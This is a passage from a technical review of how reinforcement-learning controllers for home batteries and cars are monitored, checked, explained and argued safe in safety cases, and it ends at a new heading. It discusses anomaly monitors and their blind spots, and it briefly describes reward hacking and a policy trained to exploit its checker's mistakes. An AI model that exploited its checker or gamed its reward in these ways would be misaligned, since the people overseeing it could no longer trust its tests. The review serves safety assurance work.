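Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested both. They trained an RL policy to move a box with a simulated robot arm, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. They then changed the task in five ways, ran 100 attempts with each change, and counted dangerous drops, in which the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table. For each dangerous drop, they reran the attempt from earlier and earlier moments to find the last one at which stopping the arm would have prevented the drop.

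Although the three detectors had high average AUROCs of 0.89 or 0.90, they warned in time of only 52%, 55% and 65% of dangerous drops, and raised alarms in 81% to 85% of attempts without a dangerous drop. The table shows the results for PEDM, the detector that warned in time most often. It uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action.

| Change | Dangerous drops | Preventable by stopping | Drops with a timely alarm | Alarms in attempts without a drop |
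|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box already moving | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

In most of these false alarms, the box really had changed, but the policy still avoided dropping it. The low rates of timely warning reflect both weak detection and 47 drops that stopping the arm could not have prevented. The percentages appear to be calculated from all 198 drops, including these 47. PEDM gave timely warning of about four in five of the other 151. The heavy box shows a real weakness in detection, because every drop was preventable, whereas with the moving box, stopping the arm often failed to prevent the drop.

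Haider and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 99% of normal steps passed and 1% raised false alarms. At that rate, a home battery controller would have about one false alarm a day. A car that decides ten times a second would have 360 an hour, though many would come in bursts.

A stricter threshold delays real alarms. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) added nine kinds of fault to a simulated moon landing controlled by an RL policy. PEDM had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors, at 0.874. Its threshold was the highest score it had given in a set of normal landings, and its alarm came on average 272 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334. A detector based on rolling averages and similar statistics had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.839 but raised its alarm after only 49 steps.

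| Delay | Home battery, one step every 15 minutes | Car at 30 m/s, ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 49 steps | 12 hours | 5 seconds, or 147 metres |
| 272 steps | 68 hours | 27 seconds, or 816 metres |

The delay in a moon landing doesn't reliably predict the exact delay in driving or home battery control, but the consequences would still differ between the two. RL cost the Brussels houses 90 cents a day, and at that rate 68 hours of undetected poor control would cost about €2.50.

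How well detectors work also depends on the type of fault. The best ones recognised noisy sensors almost at once. But when readings arrived late, catching 95% of the abnormal moments meant raising false alarms at 85% of the normal ones. In 2024, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues had also found that the leading detectors of the time missed some kinds of anomaly.

A fault detector can score well because its readings change over time, even when there is no fault. One detector had an AUROC of 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared the later part of each faulty landing with its beginning. The score fell to 0.54 when they compared the later part with the same moments in a landing without the fault, because the detector's readings rose towards the end of normal landings too. Similarly, if developers introduced a test fault in October, a home battery monitor could appear to detect the fault when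 it was responding to the change of season.

A second study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks. The best had an average AUROC of 0.958, and when it caught 95% of abnormal moments, it raised false alarms at 12.8% of normal ones. This average covers only the four kinds of fault that the researchers could produce at comparable strengths in all six tasks. It excludes the late readings that were hard to detect in the moon landing.

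The new detector combined a model that predicts the next state with one that infers the previous state. The second model brought no measurable benefit, so Mittag and colleagues recommend leaving it out. Averaging the last 20 scores helped more, and delayed the alarm by only about four steps. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) simplified detection further in *DEEDEE*, using just two simple statistics. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong competitors with about one 600th of the computing, which would suit the small processor in a home energy system.

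How unfamiliar an input is may be a poor predictor of danger on the road. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) counted a planner's path as an error if it was on average more than 2 metres from a human driver's path over three seconds, or hit something that the human's path avoided. A score for how unusual the scene was had an AUROC of 0.526 for predicting these errors, barely better than guessing. A monitor trained on examples of the planner's errors did much better, but it may not recognise a new kind of error. It may also rely on a trivial cue such as the driving command (to turn or go straight, for example), which alone predicted errors in the car's heading with an AUROC of 0.795.

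### Can a learned checker be independent?

Waymo uses two programs to check its driving software. In the car, a validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The Critic, which also supplies the rewards for RL training, reviews driving logs afterwards. It covers millions of miles a week and flags anything from traffic offences to uncomfortable braking, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. The company uses the flagged events to improve the next version of the software.

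Waymo describes the validation layer as an independent "hard backstop", and also as AI-based and incorporating techniques such as RL. The company doesn't explain which of the layer's checks are learned and which are fixed limits. This matters because a formula for stopping distance is much easier to verify than a neural network that classifies paths as safe or unsafe.

A checker helps most when it fails on different occasions from the system it checks. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles, and the checker misses 1% of dangerous paths at random. On average, one then gets through every million miles. Now suppose a tenth of the dangerous paths arise because the perception software failed to detect an obstacle, and the checker uses the same list of obstacles as the planner. The checker misses all of those, so about 11 get through every million miles. Tests of the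 checker on correctly detected obstacles would still show a miss rate of 1%.

A learned checker can still be fairly independent of the planner if its sensor data, training examples and training objective differ from the planner's. Developers also need to avoid rewarding the planner simply for passing the check, because RL would then favour paths that exploit the checker's mistakes. Waymo describes a large shared model that generates paths and supplies signals for validating them. The onboard validation layer is a separate component, but the shared model could cause it and the path generator to miss the same problems.

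Waymo also adapts the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from this model. It says that without a good Critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework". A Critic built from the same model only partly solves that problem. If the Critic misses a recurring driving fault, training doesn't penalise the fault and the log review doesn't flag it. Waymo also uses feedback from passengers and local people, which is more independent, as are crash records. Waymo doesn't report in either of its posts how often the validation layer rejects a path, how often it is wrong, or how many dangerous paths it misses.

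Waymo cites its validation layer as an argument against pure end-to-end networks, which it calls black boxes because engineers can't fully reconstruct how they reach a decision. Waymo's own model also produces explicit objects and road features, so the validation layer can check a path against them.

Builders of end-to-end systems can reply that a checker can work from the car's planned path without knowing the reasons for it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) takes this approach in simulation. A verifier with fixed rules checks the paths from an end-to-end network, and if it rejects them all, another planner produces and revises a recovery path. The verifier uses additional perception tools, so it may be more independent of the network than a checker that relies on the planner's own list of objects.

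This is a good reply for collisions, provided the system outputs a path a few seconds ahead and not only the next steering command. It is weaker for diagnosis, because engineers who know only that a path was bad can't tell whether the network missed a cyclist or misjudged her speed. The two designs are also more alike than they appear in this argument, because Waymo trains its model end to end too, and passes learned signals between its parts alongside the explicit objects.

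### What takes over after an alarm

A home can return to fixed rules within minutes, and in Brussels those rules cost less than RL. But a fallback that switches the battery off has to reduce the car's charging first. Otherwise the house would exceed its grid limit, as it did in the earlier overload example when the battery stopped unexpectedly.

A false alarm costs a household little, but frequent false alarms can cancel the benefit of RL. If a policy saves 20 cents a day compared with the rules, and one false alarm a day returns the house to the rules for 24 hours, the household saves nothing.

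Doing nothing is rarely a safe fallback in a moving car. In Haider and colleagues' simpler moving-box task, stopping the arm prevented only 27 of 68 drops because the box kept moving. Braking was more effective in *Dual Stress* (2026), which reran 85 simulated scenarios where its monitor had raised an alarm, applied full braking from that moment, and avoided the collision in 82. *Dual Stress* did not test braking at times without an alarm, which might have avoided many of the same collisions. The simulated vehicle also used MPC rather than RL, and full braking on a real motorway may cause a crash from behind.

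A monitor that looks further ahead gives the fallback more time, but its predictions are less certain. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors that looked 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 steps ahead. The one-step and two-step monitors reacted late and triggered the fallback often, and the researchers judged four steps the best compromise. On drives without any fault, the four-step monitor wrongly rejected 8% of what it checked, compared with 1% for the one-step monitor and 2% for the eight-step monitor. The reported success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six drives per setting, so these differences may be due to chance.

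At Level 2, the fallback is the driver. For a car at 30 m/s approaching a stationary queue, the earlier figures give 60 metres for the driver to look up and react and 75 metres to brake. The alarm therefore has to come at least 135 metres before the queue, or 4.5 seconds before the car would reach it. Average warning times can hide whether a monitor achieves this. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures the average warning before an event and counts a missed event as zero seconds:

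| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Events with an alarm | 50% | 100% |
| Warning when there is an alarm | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Average warning | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Events where the driver has 4.5 seconds | 50% | 0% |

Monitor B would still help, since braking late reduces the speed of impact. But a buyer who saw only the average would think the two monitors were equally good.

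False alarms also weaken the driver's response. If the driver has to intervene once in 20 hours and the monitor raises one false alarm an hour, about 95% of alarms are false, and a driver could reasonably learn to ignore them all.

An attentive driver is a more independent check than any of the programs described above, because human eyes and experience have little in common with the car's cameras and training data. The driver may see a cyclist whom both the planner and its monitor have missed. If the driver is looking away, no alarm will sound for that cyclist. The car therefore needs to monitor the driver continuously, not just call for help when the software has trouble. A camera can detect whether the driver's eyes are on the road but not whether the driver has understood the scene, so a good attention score is weaker evidence of understanding than a measurement of how the driver responds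 to a real hazard.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car needs another fallback, such as slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. A Level 2 car then has to perform a simple version of the manoeuvre required at Level 4, without the supporting evidence a Level 4 car would need.

### Policies that people can read

Ruddick illustrates the difference between readable and unreadable policies with a battery that charges at 1 kW when a sensor detects sunshine and discharges at 1 kW when it doesn't. A decision tree, a neural network and another common type of model can all produce exactly this behaviour. Anyone can read the rule from the tree, but they would have to work it out from the network's numbers.

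TreeC finds such trees by search. It stores each tree as a list of numbers that specify which input to check at each branch, the value at which to split it, and the action to take at the end of each path. It generates many of these lists, tests the trees in simulation, and uses the best to generate the next set. Finally, it removes any branches that the simulation never used.

The finished tree is the policy itself, so the rules a reader sees are the ones the controller uses. In Brussels, the researchers could read the tree to see why one house kept charging its battery overnight in spring. However, once the unused branches are removed, the tree has no separate rule for situations that were missing from the training data. An unusual input follows one of the remaining branches, and a reader has to notice that a rule is missing. Large trees are also hard to follow. To display one tree from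 a grid benchmark, Ruddick left out the branches that the controller had reached ten times or fewer during evaluation, though a safety engineer might want to see those branches.

Engineers have no comparable tree for a policy that works from camera images, so they have to explain driving networks after training.

### Explanations added afterwards

*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* tried two kinds of after-the-fact explanation on a building with solar panels and a battery at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The researchers trained six RL algorithms on measurements from the summer of 2024, keeping a fifth of the data for testing. The best, A2C, scored €568 more than the existing controller. They then trained a decision tree to imitate A2C, reducing the actions to charging, discharging and doing nothing. According to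 the tree, the policy discharges the battery when it is more than 90% full, and otherwise acts mainly on prices, the battery's power and the humidity.

When the tree controlled the battery itself, it scored only €29 more than the existing controller, about 5% of the policy's gain, so it left out most of what made the policy profitable. The researchers acknowledge that the tree is only an approximation, and suggest that an owner who wants transparency could use it instead of the existing controller. Another tree, trained to imitate the existing controller, scored €1,420 less than that controller. An explanation can therefore fit the general pattern of a controller's decisions but get the most important ones wrong.

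The explanation also changed with the data. The researchers applied the same A2C policy, without retraining, to a simulated building and fitted a new tree to its decisions. This tree relied mainly on two inputs, state of charge and solar output. Each tree may describe the policy fairly in its own setting, but neither describes the policy in general.

The second kind of explanation comes from removing one input, retraining the policy and comparing the scores. The table shows the results in euros for A2C and PPO, which the Nashville traffic experiment also used.

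| Input removed | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 568 | 223 |
| State of charge | −294 | −368 |
| Price | 31 | 310 |
| Humidity | 33 | 342 |
| Current demand | 591 | 436 |
| Demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 |

Both A2C and PPO did worse without the state of charge, as one would expect. For A2C, humidity appears to matter as much as the price of electricity, while PPO did better when either was removed. Humidity may be a proxy for the weather or the time of day, but differences this erratic could also come from chance in training. A more fundamental problem is that retraining produces a new policy, so the comparison shows which information helps an algorithm learn but not why the original policy charged the battery at a particular moment.

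The researchers rejected a third method, the widely used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, because they considered its results unstable for RL. They didn't test whether any of the explanations helped people predict what the controller would do or notice its mistakes.

Some newer driving models generate a short description of their planned maneuver before producing a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the path matches this description. If the text describes slowing for a pedestrian but the path speeds up, something is wrong. A match is weaker evidence, because the model could slow the car for another reason and still produce a plausible sentence about the pedestrian. Engineers can test this by removing the pedestrian from the input and checking whether the car still slows.

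The same kind of test works for a home battery. If the policy discharged at 18:00, an engineer can run it again with a lower price and see whether the action changes. The test uses the policy itself rather than a simplified copy, but the result applies only to that situation and that change. If the change is unrealistic, the result may be meaningless.

### What a log must record

To repeat a decision in this way, engineers need the exact input the policy received. They can't rely on reconstructing it later from meter readings, because the readings may have arrived late or in the wrong order. They also need the software version and, if the policy varies its actions at random, the random numbers it used. If the policy keeps learning, the version has to include the network's parameters at the time of the decision. The Brussels agents updated theirs after every four decisions, producing 24 versions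 a day for each house.

The log must keep the requested action, the action after any correction by the safety layer, and what the equipment actually did. Mittag and colleagues, for example, record commanded and executed actions separately. If the policy requested 2 kW and a battery that had stopped responding delivered nothing, someone reading a log of requests alone would wrongly conclude that the battery had supplied the house. The log should also include the monitor's scores and alarm thresholds. In a Level 2 car, it should record when the system switched on and off, its warnings, and the driver's steering, braking and gaze direction.

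A home battery controller's records are small enough to store in full. Thirty numbers every 15 minutes take up less than 10 megabytes a year, and recording them every 5 seconds, as often as the Brussels safety layer ran, takes about 1.5 gigabytes. A car with eight cameras, each producing ten uncompressed colour images of 1.2 megapixels a second, generates about a terabyte an hour. Compression reduces this greatly, but a manufacturer will still probably keep full images only around selected events, such as a crash, hard braking or a monitor's alarm. If the car passes dangerously close to a cyclist without any of these events occurring, there may be no images to help explain why.

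## Safety cases for learned controllers

Proofs, simulations, road records and logs each provide part of the evidence about whether a controller is safe. A safety case combines them in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and some are very large. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024), a master's thesis from York University in Toronto, mentions an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to about 400 other documents.

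### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this house never draws more than 40 amperes from the grid". Evidence, such as measurements at the main breaker, establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the engineers took the measurements while every large appliance was running and the battery was empty. Without that explanation, a reader couldn't tell whether the engineers had measured only when demand was low.

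Engineers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is narrow enough to support directly. Many draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a symbol for claims that still lack support, so readers can see where the case is unfinished.

Lee and colleagues explain why this method suits AI systems less well than aircraft. A classical case starts from a specification, and engineers can trace each component's behaviour back to it. With a large trained network, developers find out what it can do only after training. They also often have to judge it against an alternative that nobody certified. In the two applications here, those alternatives are human drivers and the usual solar rule. Lee and colleagues mainly discuss generative AI, but both difficulties apply to RL.

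The claims in a safety case should come from a systematic search for hazards. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of component failures. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to take it (not braking for a queue), take it in the wrong situation (braking hard with a lorry close behind), take it too early or late (braking half a second late), or stop it too soon (releasing the brakes before the car has stopped).

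Senczyszyn and colleagues then disturbed a simulated drone to see which of these errors occurred. It kept a safe distance from obstacles in all ordinary flights, in 90% of flights with a new type of obstacle and in 55% of flights in heavy wind. After they added wind to the training, the heavy-wind figure rose to 95%. The added training fixed a weakness they had thought to look for, but it is little evidence of how the drone would cope with a disturbance nobody has tried.

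### AMLAS-RL stage by stage

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, England, publishes *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a six-stage process for building a safety case while developing a learned component. AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted it for RL as AMLAS-RL.

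| Stage | What the team produces | What changes for RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | A version that machine-learning engineers can work to | Requirements apply to sequences of actions, so they overlap with those for the whole system |
| 3. Data | Datasets for training, testing and verification | Plans for training, testing and verification replace the datasets |
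| 4. Learning | A trained model and internal test results | The development log must include the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | Tests must look beyond the reward and search for reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests and a log of errors | The log must cover sequences of situations |

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the process on the simulated delivery robot described in the first section. It starts each mission with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step, even when standing still. In stage 1, a hazard study finds that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could harm the goods, and that recovering a damaged robot puts staff at risk. The robot must therefore meet three requirements:

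- It reaches its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

Stage 2 involves little work in this example because the policy controls all of the robot's movement, so the requirements can stay as they are. If RL controlled only the steering, engineers would have to decide how much of each requirement depended on steering. For a pedestrian detector, they would have to translate "do not hit pedestrians" into an acceptable rate of missed detections.

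Stage 3 of AMLAS changes most for RL. It requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In RL, the simulator generates the data as the policy acts, so these requirements apply to the simulator and to how the team uses it. For example, accurate data require realistic physics, and complete data require the simulator to cover all the conditions the robot will meet.

The developers write a training plan and an internal test plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers are not allowed to see, so they cannot tune the policy to pass its tests. The robot's training plan allows 500 practice missions. Each can last up to 500 time steps, twice what the robot's energy supply permits, to give it more time to explore. The internal test has 1,000 missions with every object in a random place. The verification team adds 250 missions that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres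 from the obstacle.

In stage 4, the developers reward the robot for getting closer to its goal and penalise it by 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision. The printed formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, which would reward the robot for crashing. The software probably used the correct signs, since the collision rate was low.

The robot failed in stage 5, so it never reached stage 6, the last stage. Imrie and colleagues explain that in stage 6 the team would test whole deliveries and record the sequence of actions before each crash, since the last wheel command may not have caused it. They would also look for signs of reward hacking, such as the robot having learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which could score well but damage the goods.

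### Did the robot pass?

| | Requirement | Internal test (1,000 missions) | General verification (500) | Starts near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

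The robot missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3. The developers' test had found no problem because it placed everything at random. This is a good reason to have a separate verification plan.

The success rates are less conclusive than they look. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a success rate *p* measured over *n* missions is

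$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The robot succeeded in 60.2% of 1,000 missions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 63%, so its true success rate could easily be below the required 60%. Its failure to reach 60% near the obstacle is just as uncertain, because the 57.6% success rate there comes from only 250 missions and has an interval of 51% to 64%. The robot may do no worse near the obstacle than elsewhere.

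More missions would show whether the policy meets the requirement, but a policy this close to the limit needs a great many. If its true success rate is 60.4%, it would take about 57,000 missions for the interval to rise above 60%, compared with about 350 if the rate is 65%. Developers can therefore avoid a lot of testing by aiming for a success rate well above the requirement.

The requirement limits the time each mission spends in unsafe zones, but the table gives averages. An average of 23.48 time steps means that some missions exceeded the limit of 20, but an average of 15.51 does not mean that every mission stayed below it. If 73% of missions spent 21 time steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none, the average would be only 15.3. The team needed to report the share of missions over the limit.

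About a third of the missions ended without an arrival or a collision, which means the robot ran out of energy. Under the requirements, this counts only as an unsuccessful mission. A driverless car would need a separate requirement covering stops in the middle of traffic.

The model-checking column comes from a simplified mathematical model. The verification team reduced each moment to the robot's status, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and unsafe zones. They used 5,000 simulated missions to estimate how often each state follows another. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability of each outcome. The calculation is rigorous, but its input probabilities are estimated from the same simulator. The simplified state leaves out the robot's direction, so the model treats a robot heading for the obstacle like one driving away from it.

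The printed formulas for this check appear to swap two labels. The paper numbers a collision as state 2 and an arrival as state 3, but its formulas require state 2 in at least 60% of missions and state 3 in at most 10%, which would require the robot to crash in most missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a misprint. A reviewer of a safety case for a real product would also have to check the formulas in the software.

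### Other approaches

AMLAS-RL produces evidence about one trained policy. Bragg and Habli instead outlined a safety argument for a system that keeps learning. The argument has to show that the current configuration is safe and that the system can change its behaviour without creating new hazards. If the system can't change without creating new hazards, it must be able to move safely into a fail-safe state.

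A home battery controller that retrains every night could follow this outline by keeping yesterday's policy until the new one had passed tests on a set of replayed days, and returning to fixed rules if neither policy was trustworthy. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for each claim to later work. The claim about safe changes is the hardest to support because retraining can alter unrelated behaviour. Bragg and Habli also raise the possibility of an RL system writing and updating its own safety case, which they call highly contentious.

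Sivakumar's thesis includes a safety case for an RL controller in a physical laboratory model car, the Quanser QCar. The car has to cross a junction without traffic lights while up to three other model cars do the same, some cautiously and some aggressively. Other researchers had already built and tested the controller, so the case uses only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS. It leaves out independent verification, the stage that exposed the delivery robot's weakness.

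One requirement is that the QCar avoids collisions at least 96% of the time. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes at least 74 independent, collision-free crossings. The thesis relies on the original researchers' results for evidence and describes four scenarios, which are too few by themselves. Another requirement is that the car performs as expected in every situation it may meet within its operating conditions, which no number of test runs could establish. Writing the safety case after the controller is built also makes it easy to choose requirements that the controller already meets.

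*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a framework that replaces many of the claims in a safety case with questions. Its 17 questions cover readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control, and developers have to support each answer with evidence.

Three RL specialists tried the SAFE-RL framework on their own projects, two with small drones and one with ground vehicles. One question was whether the system could detect unfamiliar situations. A specialist admitted to having no complete answer and assumed that the drone would have some kind of detector on board. All three specialists had helped to develop the framework, so the trial doesn't show whether SAFE-RL finds more problems than an ordinary safety case would.

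Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, take instructions in ordinary language as well as camera images. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two reusable arguments for these models. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as to reverse towards a pedestrian, and the other that it accepts safe ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that ignored every instruction would satisfy the first. Yu and colleagues applied the arguments to SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator. The arguments concern the instructions a car receives rather than how developers trained it, so a car trained by RL would need further arguments about its policy.

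### Waymo's twelve criteria

The most detailed public example from industry is Waymo's. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria the company applies before releasing new software or expanding its driverless service.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design weaknesses and foreseeable misuse |
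| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a model driver when other road users cause a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
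| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones appear |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and deadlines for closing them |
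| Field safety | New dangers in service, and whether to suspend operations |

The specialist in charge of each method reports on the proposed release. A committee of senior staff drafts a recommendation, and a safety board decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a deployment.

The board can also approve a release with restrictions on weather, location or mileage. A mileage limit reduces the harm a fault can do before anyone notices it. For example, if a new version had a fault that caused one serious crash per million miles, a limit of 50,000 miles in the first week would keep the expected number of such crashes that week to 0.05.

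Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* tells outsiders what the company checks, and it presents its publication as a new level of transparency for the industry. Waymo sets a target for each criterion before each review, but the paper doesn't include the targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the checks are or by how much a release passed.

The criteria apply to any driving technology, and none specifically covers the reward function or the training process. Favarò and colleagues deliberately leave development practices out of the paper and say that the criteria are not sufficient by themselves. AMLAS-RL covers much of what is missing, so a company that trains its driving software with RL could use both.

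### Vehicle standards

Four standards are most relevant to a safety case for a learned driving policy. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a computer fault that makes a car accelerate by itself. Engineers grade each hazard by the severity of the possible injuries, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how many drivers could avoid the harm. The grades determine how rigorous the development must be, on a scale from A to D.

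For a fault that could kill someone and would matter on most trips, the standard requires level B if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, level C if between 90% and 99% could, and level D, the strictest, if fewer than 90% could. The grade for a Level 2 car therefore depends on how well the supervising driver can be expected to respond, which may change as the software improves.

A policy can also cause a crash when nothing has malfunctioned. If the cameras, computer and brakes all work but the network misjudges a gap, the hazard comes under ISO 21448. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes that standard's subject as "correct but inadequate function". Engineers have to reduce the risk in scenarios they know to be dangerous and search for others they don't yet know about. Most of the simulation methods described earlier could help with that search.

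ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It extends the other two ISO standards to the development of learned components, including their safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. UL 4600 requires a complete safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision, including an independent assessment, but leaves the choice of methods to the developer. Its scope fits Level 4 much better than Level 2.

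None of the four sets a maximum crash rate or a standard test for RL policies, so two companies could follow all of them and still disagree about how safe a car needs to be.

### Battery and inverter standards

Standards for home batteries mostly set tests for the equipment. Under IEC 62619, an international standard for industrial and stationary lithium batteries, laboratories short-circuit, overheat, overcharge and drop cells or batteries, and also test the battery management system (BMS). In the United States, UL 9540 covers complete storage systems, and UL 9540A is a method for testing how a fire spreads from one cell to others.

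IEC 62109 covers electric shock, fire and similar hazards from inverters. The American standards UL 1741 and IEEE 1547 cover how an inverter responds to abnormal voltage or frequency on the grid. They also require the inverter to stop supplying the local grid during a power cut, because otherwise it could electrocute someone repairing the line.

None of these standards appears to include a test for a learned energy management system (EMS). They require the equipment to protect itself whatever commands the EMS sends, as the BMS already does for the battery cells. If a manufacturer relied on the learned policy to prevent a fire, the policy would probably have to meet general standards for safety-related software, which is hard for a neural network.

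Individually certified devices can still overload a house when they run together, as the battery and car charger could in the earlier example. UL 3141, another American standard, covers power control systems, which keep the current in a building's wiring below a set limit. A safety layer like the one in Brussels does a similar job. A test that measured current could have exposed the Brussels layer's error about reactive power before the main breaker tripped. But even certifying the limiter would not show that the policy saves money or keeps enough energy for a power cut.

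### An illustrative safety case for a home battery

In this hypothetical safety case, the top claim is that a frozen RL policy is acceptably safe for controlling a 10 kWh battery and a car charger in one house. The house has a 40-ampere grid connection and an hourly electricity tariff.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The grid connection stays within 40 amperes | Tests of the safety layer with the car charging and the battery suddenly switched off | A device that responds too slowly |
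| The battery stays within its electrical and temperature limits | Certification, and a week of deliberately bad commands | A change to the BMS software |
| The house keeps 2 kWh for power cuts | A minimum reserve that the policy can't use, and a practice power cut | A battery that misreports its charge |
| The household never loses much compared with fixed rules | A daily cost comparison, with an automatic return to the rules after a €10 loss | A mistake in the tariff data |

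The first claim depends on whether the safety layer counts the battery's output when it limits charging. In the earlier example, the house uses 3 kW and the battery supplies 1.5 kW. Under the 8.7 kW limit the Brussels researchers adopted, the car could charge at 7.2 kW as long as the battery kept working. If the layer left out the battery's output, the car could charge at only 5.7 kW, but losing the battery would not cause an overload. A 15 kWh charge would take about 33 minutes longer. That delay matters little for a car parked all night, and the safety case would no longer have to assume that the battery keeps working.

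The 2 kWh reserve would run a 200-watt load, such as a refrigerator and a small medical device, for about ten hours. If the policy lost 90 cents a day, the average in Brussels, it would reach the €10 limit after 11 days and the house would return to fixed rules.

None of these claims requires the policy to make good decisions. The safety layer, the BMS, the fixed reserve and the loss limit restrict the harm a poor policy can do, so engineers can test these simple parts instead of verifying the neural network. A new tariff would require new cost tests, but most of the electrical evidence would still apply. By contrast, a safety case for a car must include claims about the policy's decisions.

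### Confirmation bias

Dearstyne and colleagues criticise traditional safety cases because affirming a claim may reinforce bias. Someone who has to show that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is, and may give less thought to how it could fail. This has happened in conventional engineering, where a fire on a British Nimrod patrol aircraft killed all 14 people on board in 2006. The official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was already safe and had missed serious hazards.

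Well-written safety arguments have also become easy to produce. Sivakumar had GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, write safety cases and compared them with published ones. The generated cases were similar in meaning but only moderately accurate. A reviewer who expects a system to be safe may miss errors in a document that reads well.

One reply is to have the safety case written by people independent of those who developed or carried out the safety methods, as Waymo does, according to Favarò and colleagues. Those specialists then check the case for accuracy, and a third reviewer looks for bias. This should catch honest mistakes and wishful thinking, but the third reviewer also works inside the company and may share its interest in a release. The independent assessment that UL 4600 requires addresses part of that problem.

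Another reply is to make the search for failures part of the process. AMLAS-RL does this with its hidden verification plan, SAFE-RL with its questions, and the home battery sketch with its last column. The delivery robot example gives this approach some support, because the robot's failure appeared only when the verification team chose difficult starting positions. However, the example is constructed, and the same paper presents a figure of 60.2%, with no statement of confidence, as a sign that the robot met its requirement.

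Without a safety case, a company would still have to decide whether to release its software, but its assumptions would be harder to find and challenge. Publishing the case would help most, because it could then be examined by outsiders, who have no reason to want it to succeed. Waymo could start by publishing the targets for its twelve criteria before a release and the results afterwards.

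## Approval, incident reporting and liability

The law determines who can examine a manufacturer's evidence, and when. In the United States, a carmaker can sell a driver-assistance system without showing anyone its safety case, whereas in Europe a government authority must approve the system first. Neither requires approval of the policy in a home battery. After a failure has caused harm, a regulator or court may demand the evidence.

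### Cars before sale

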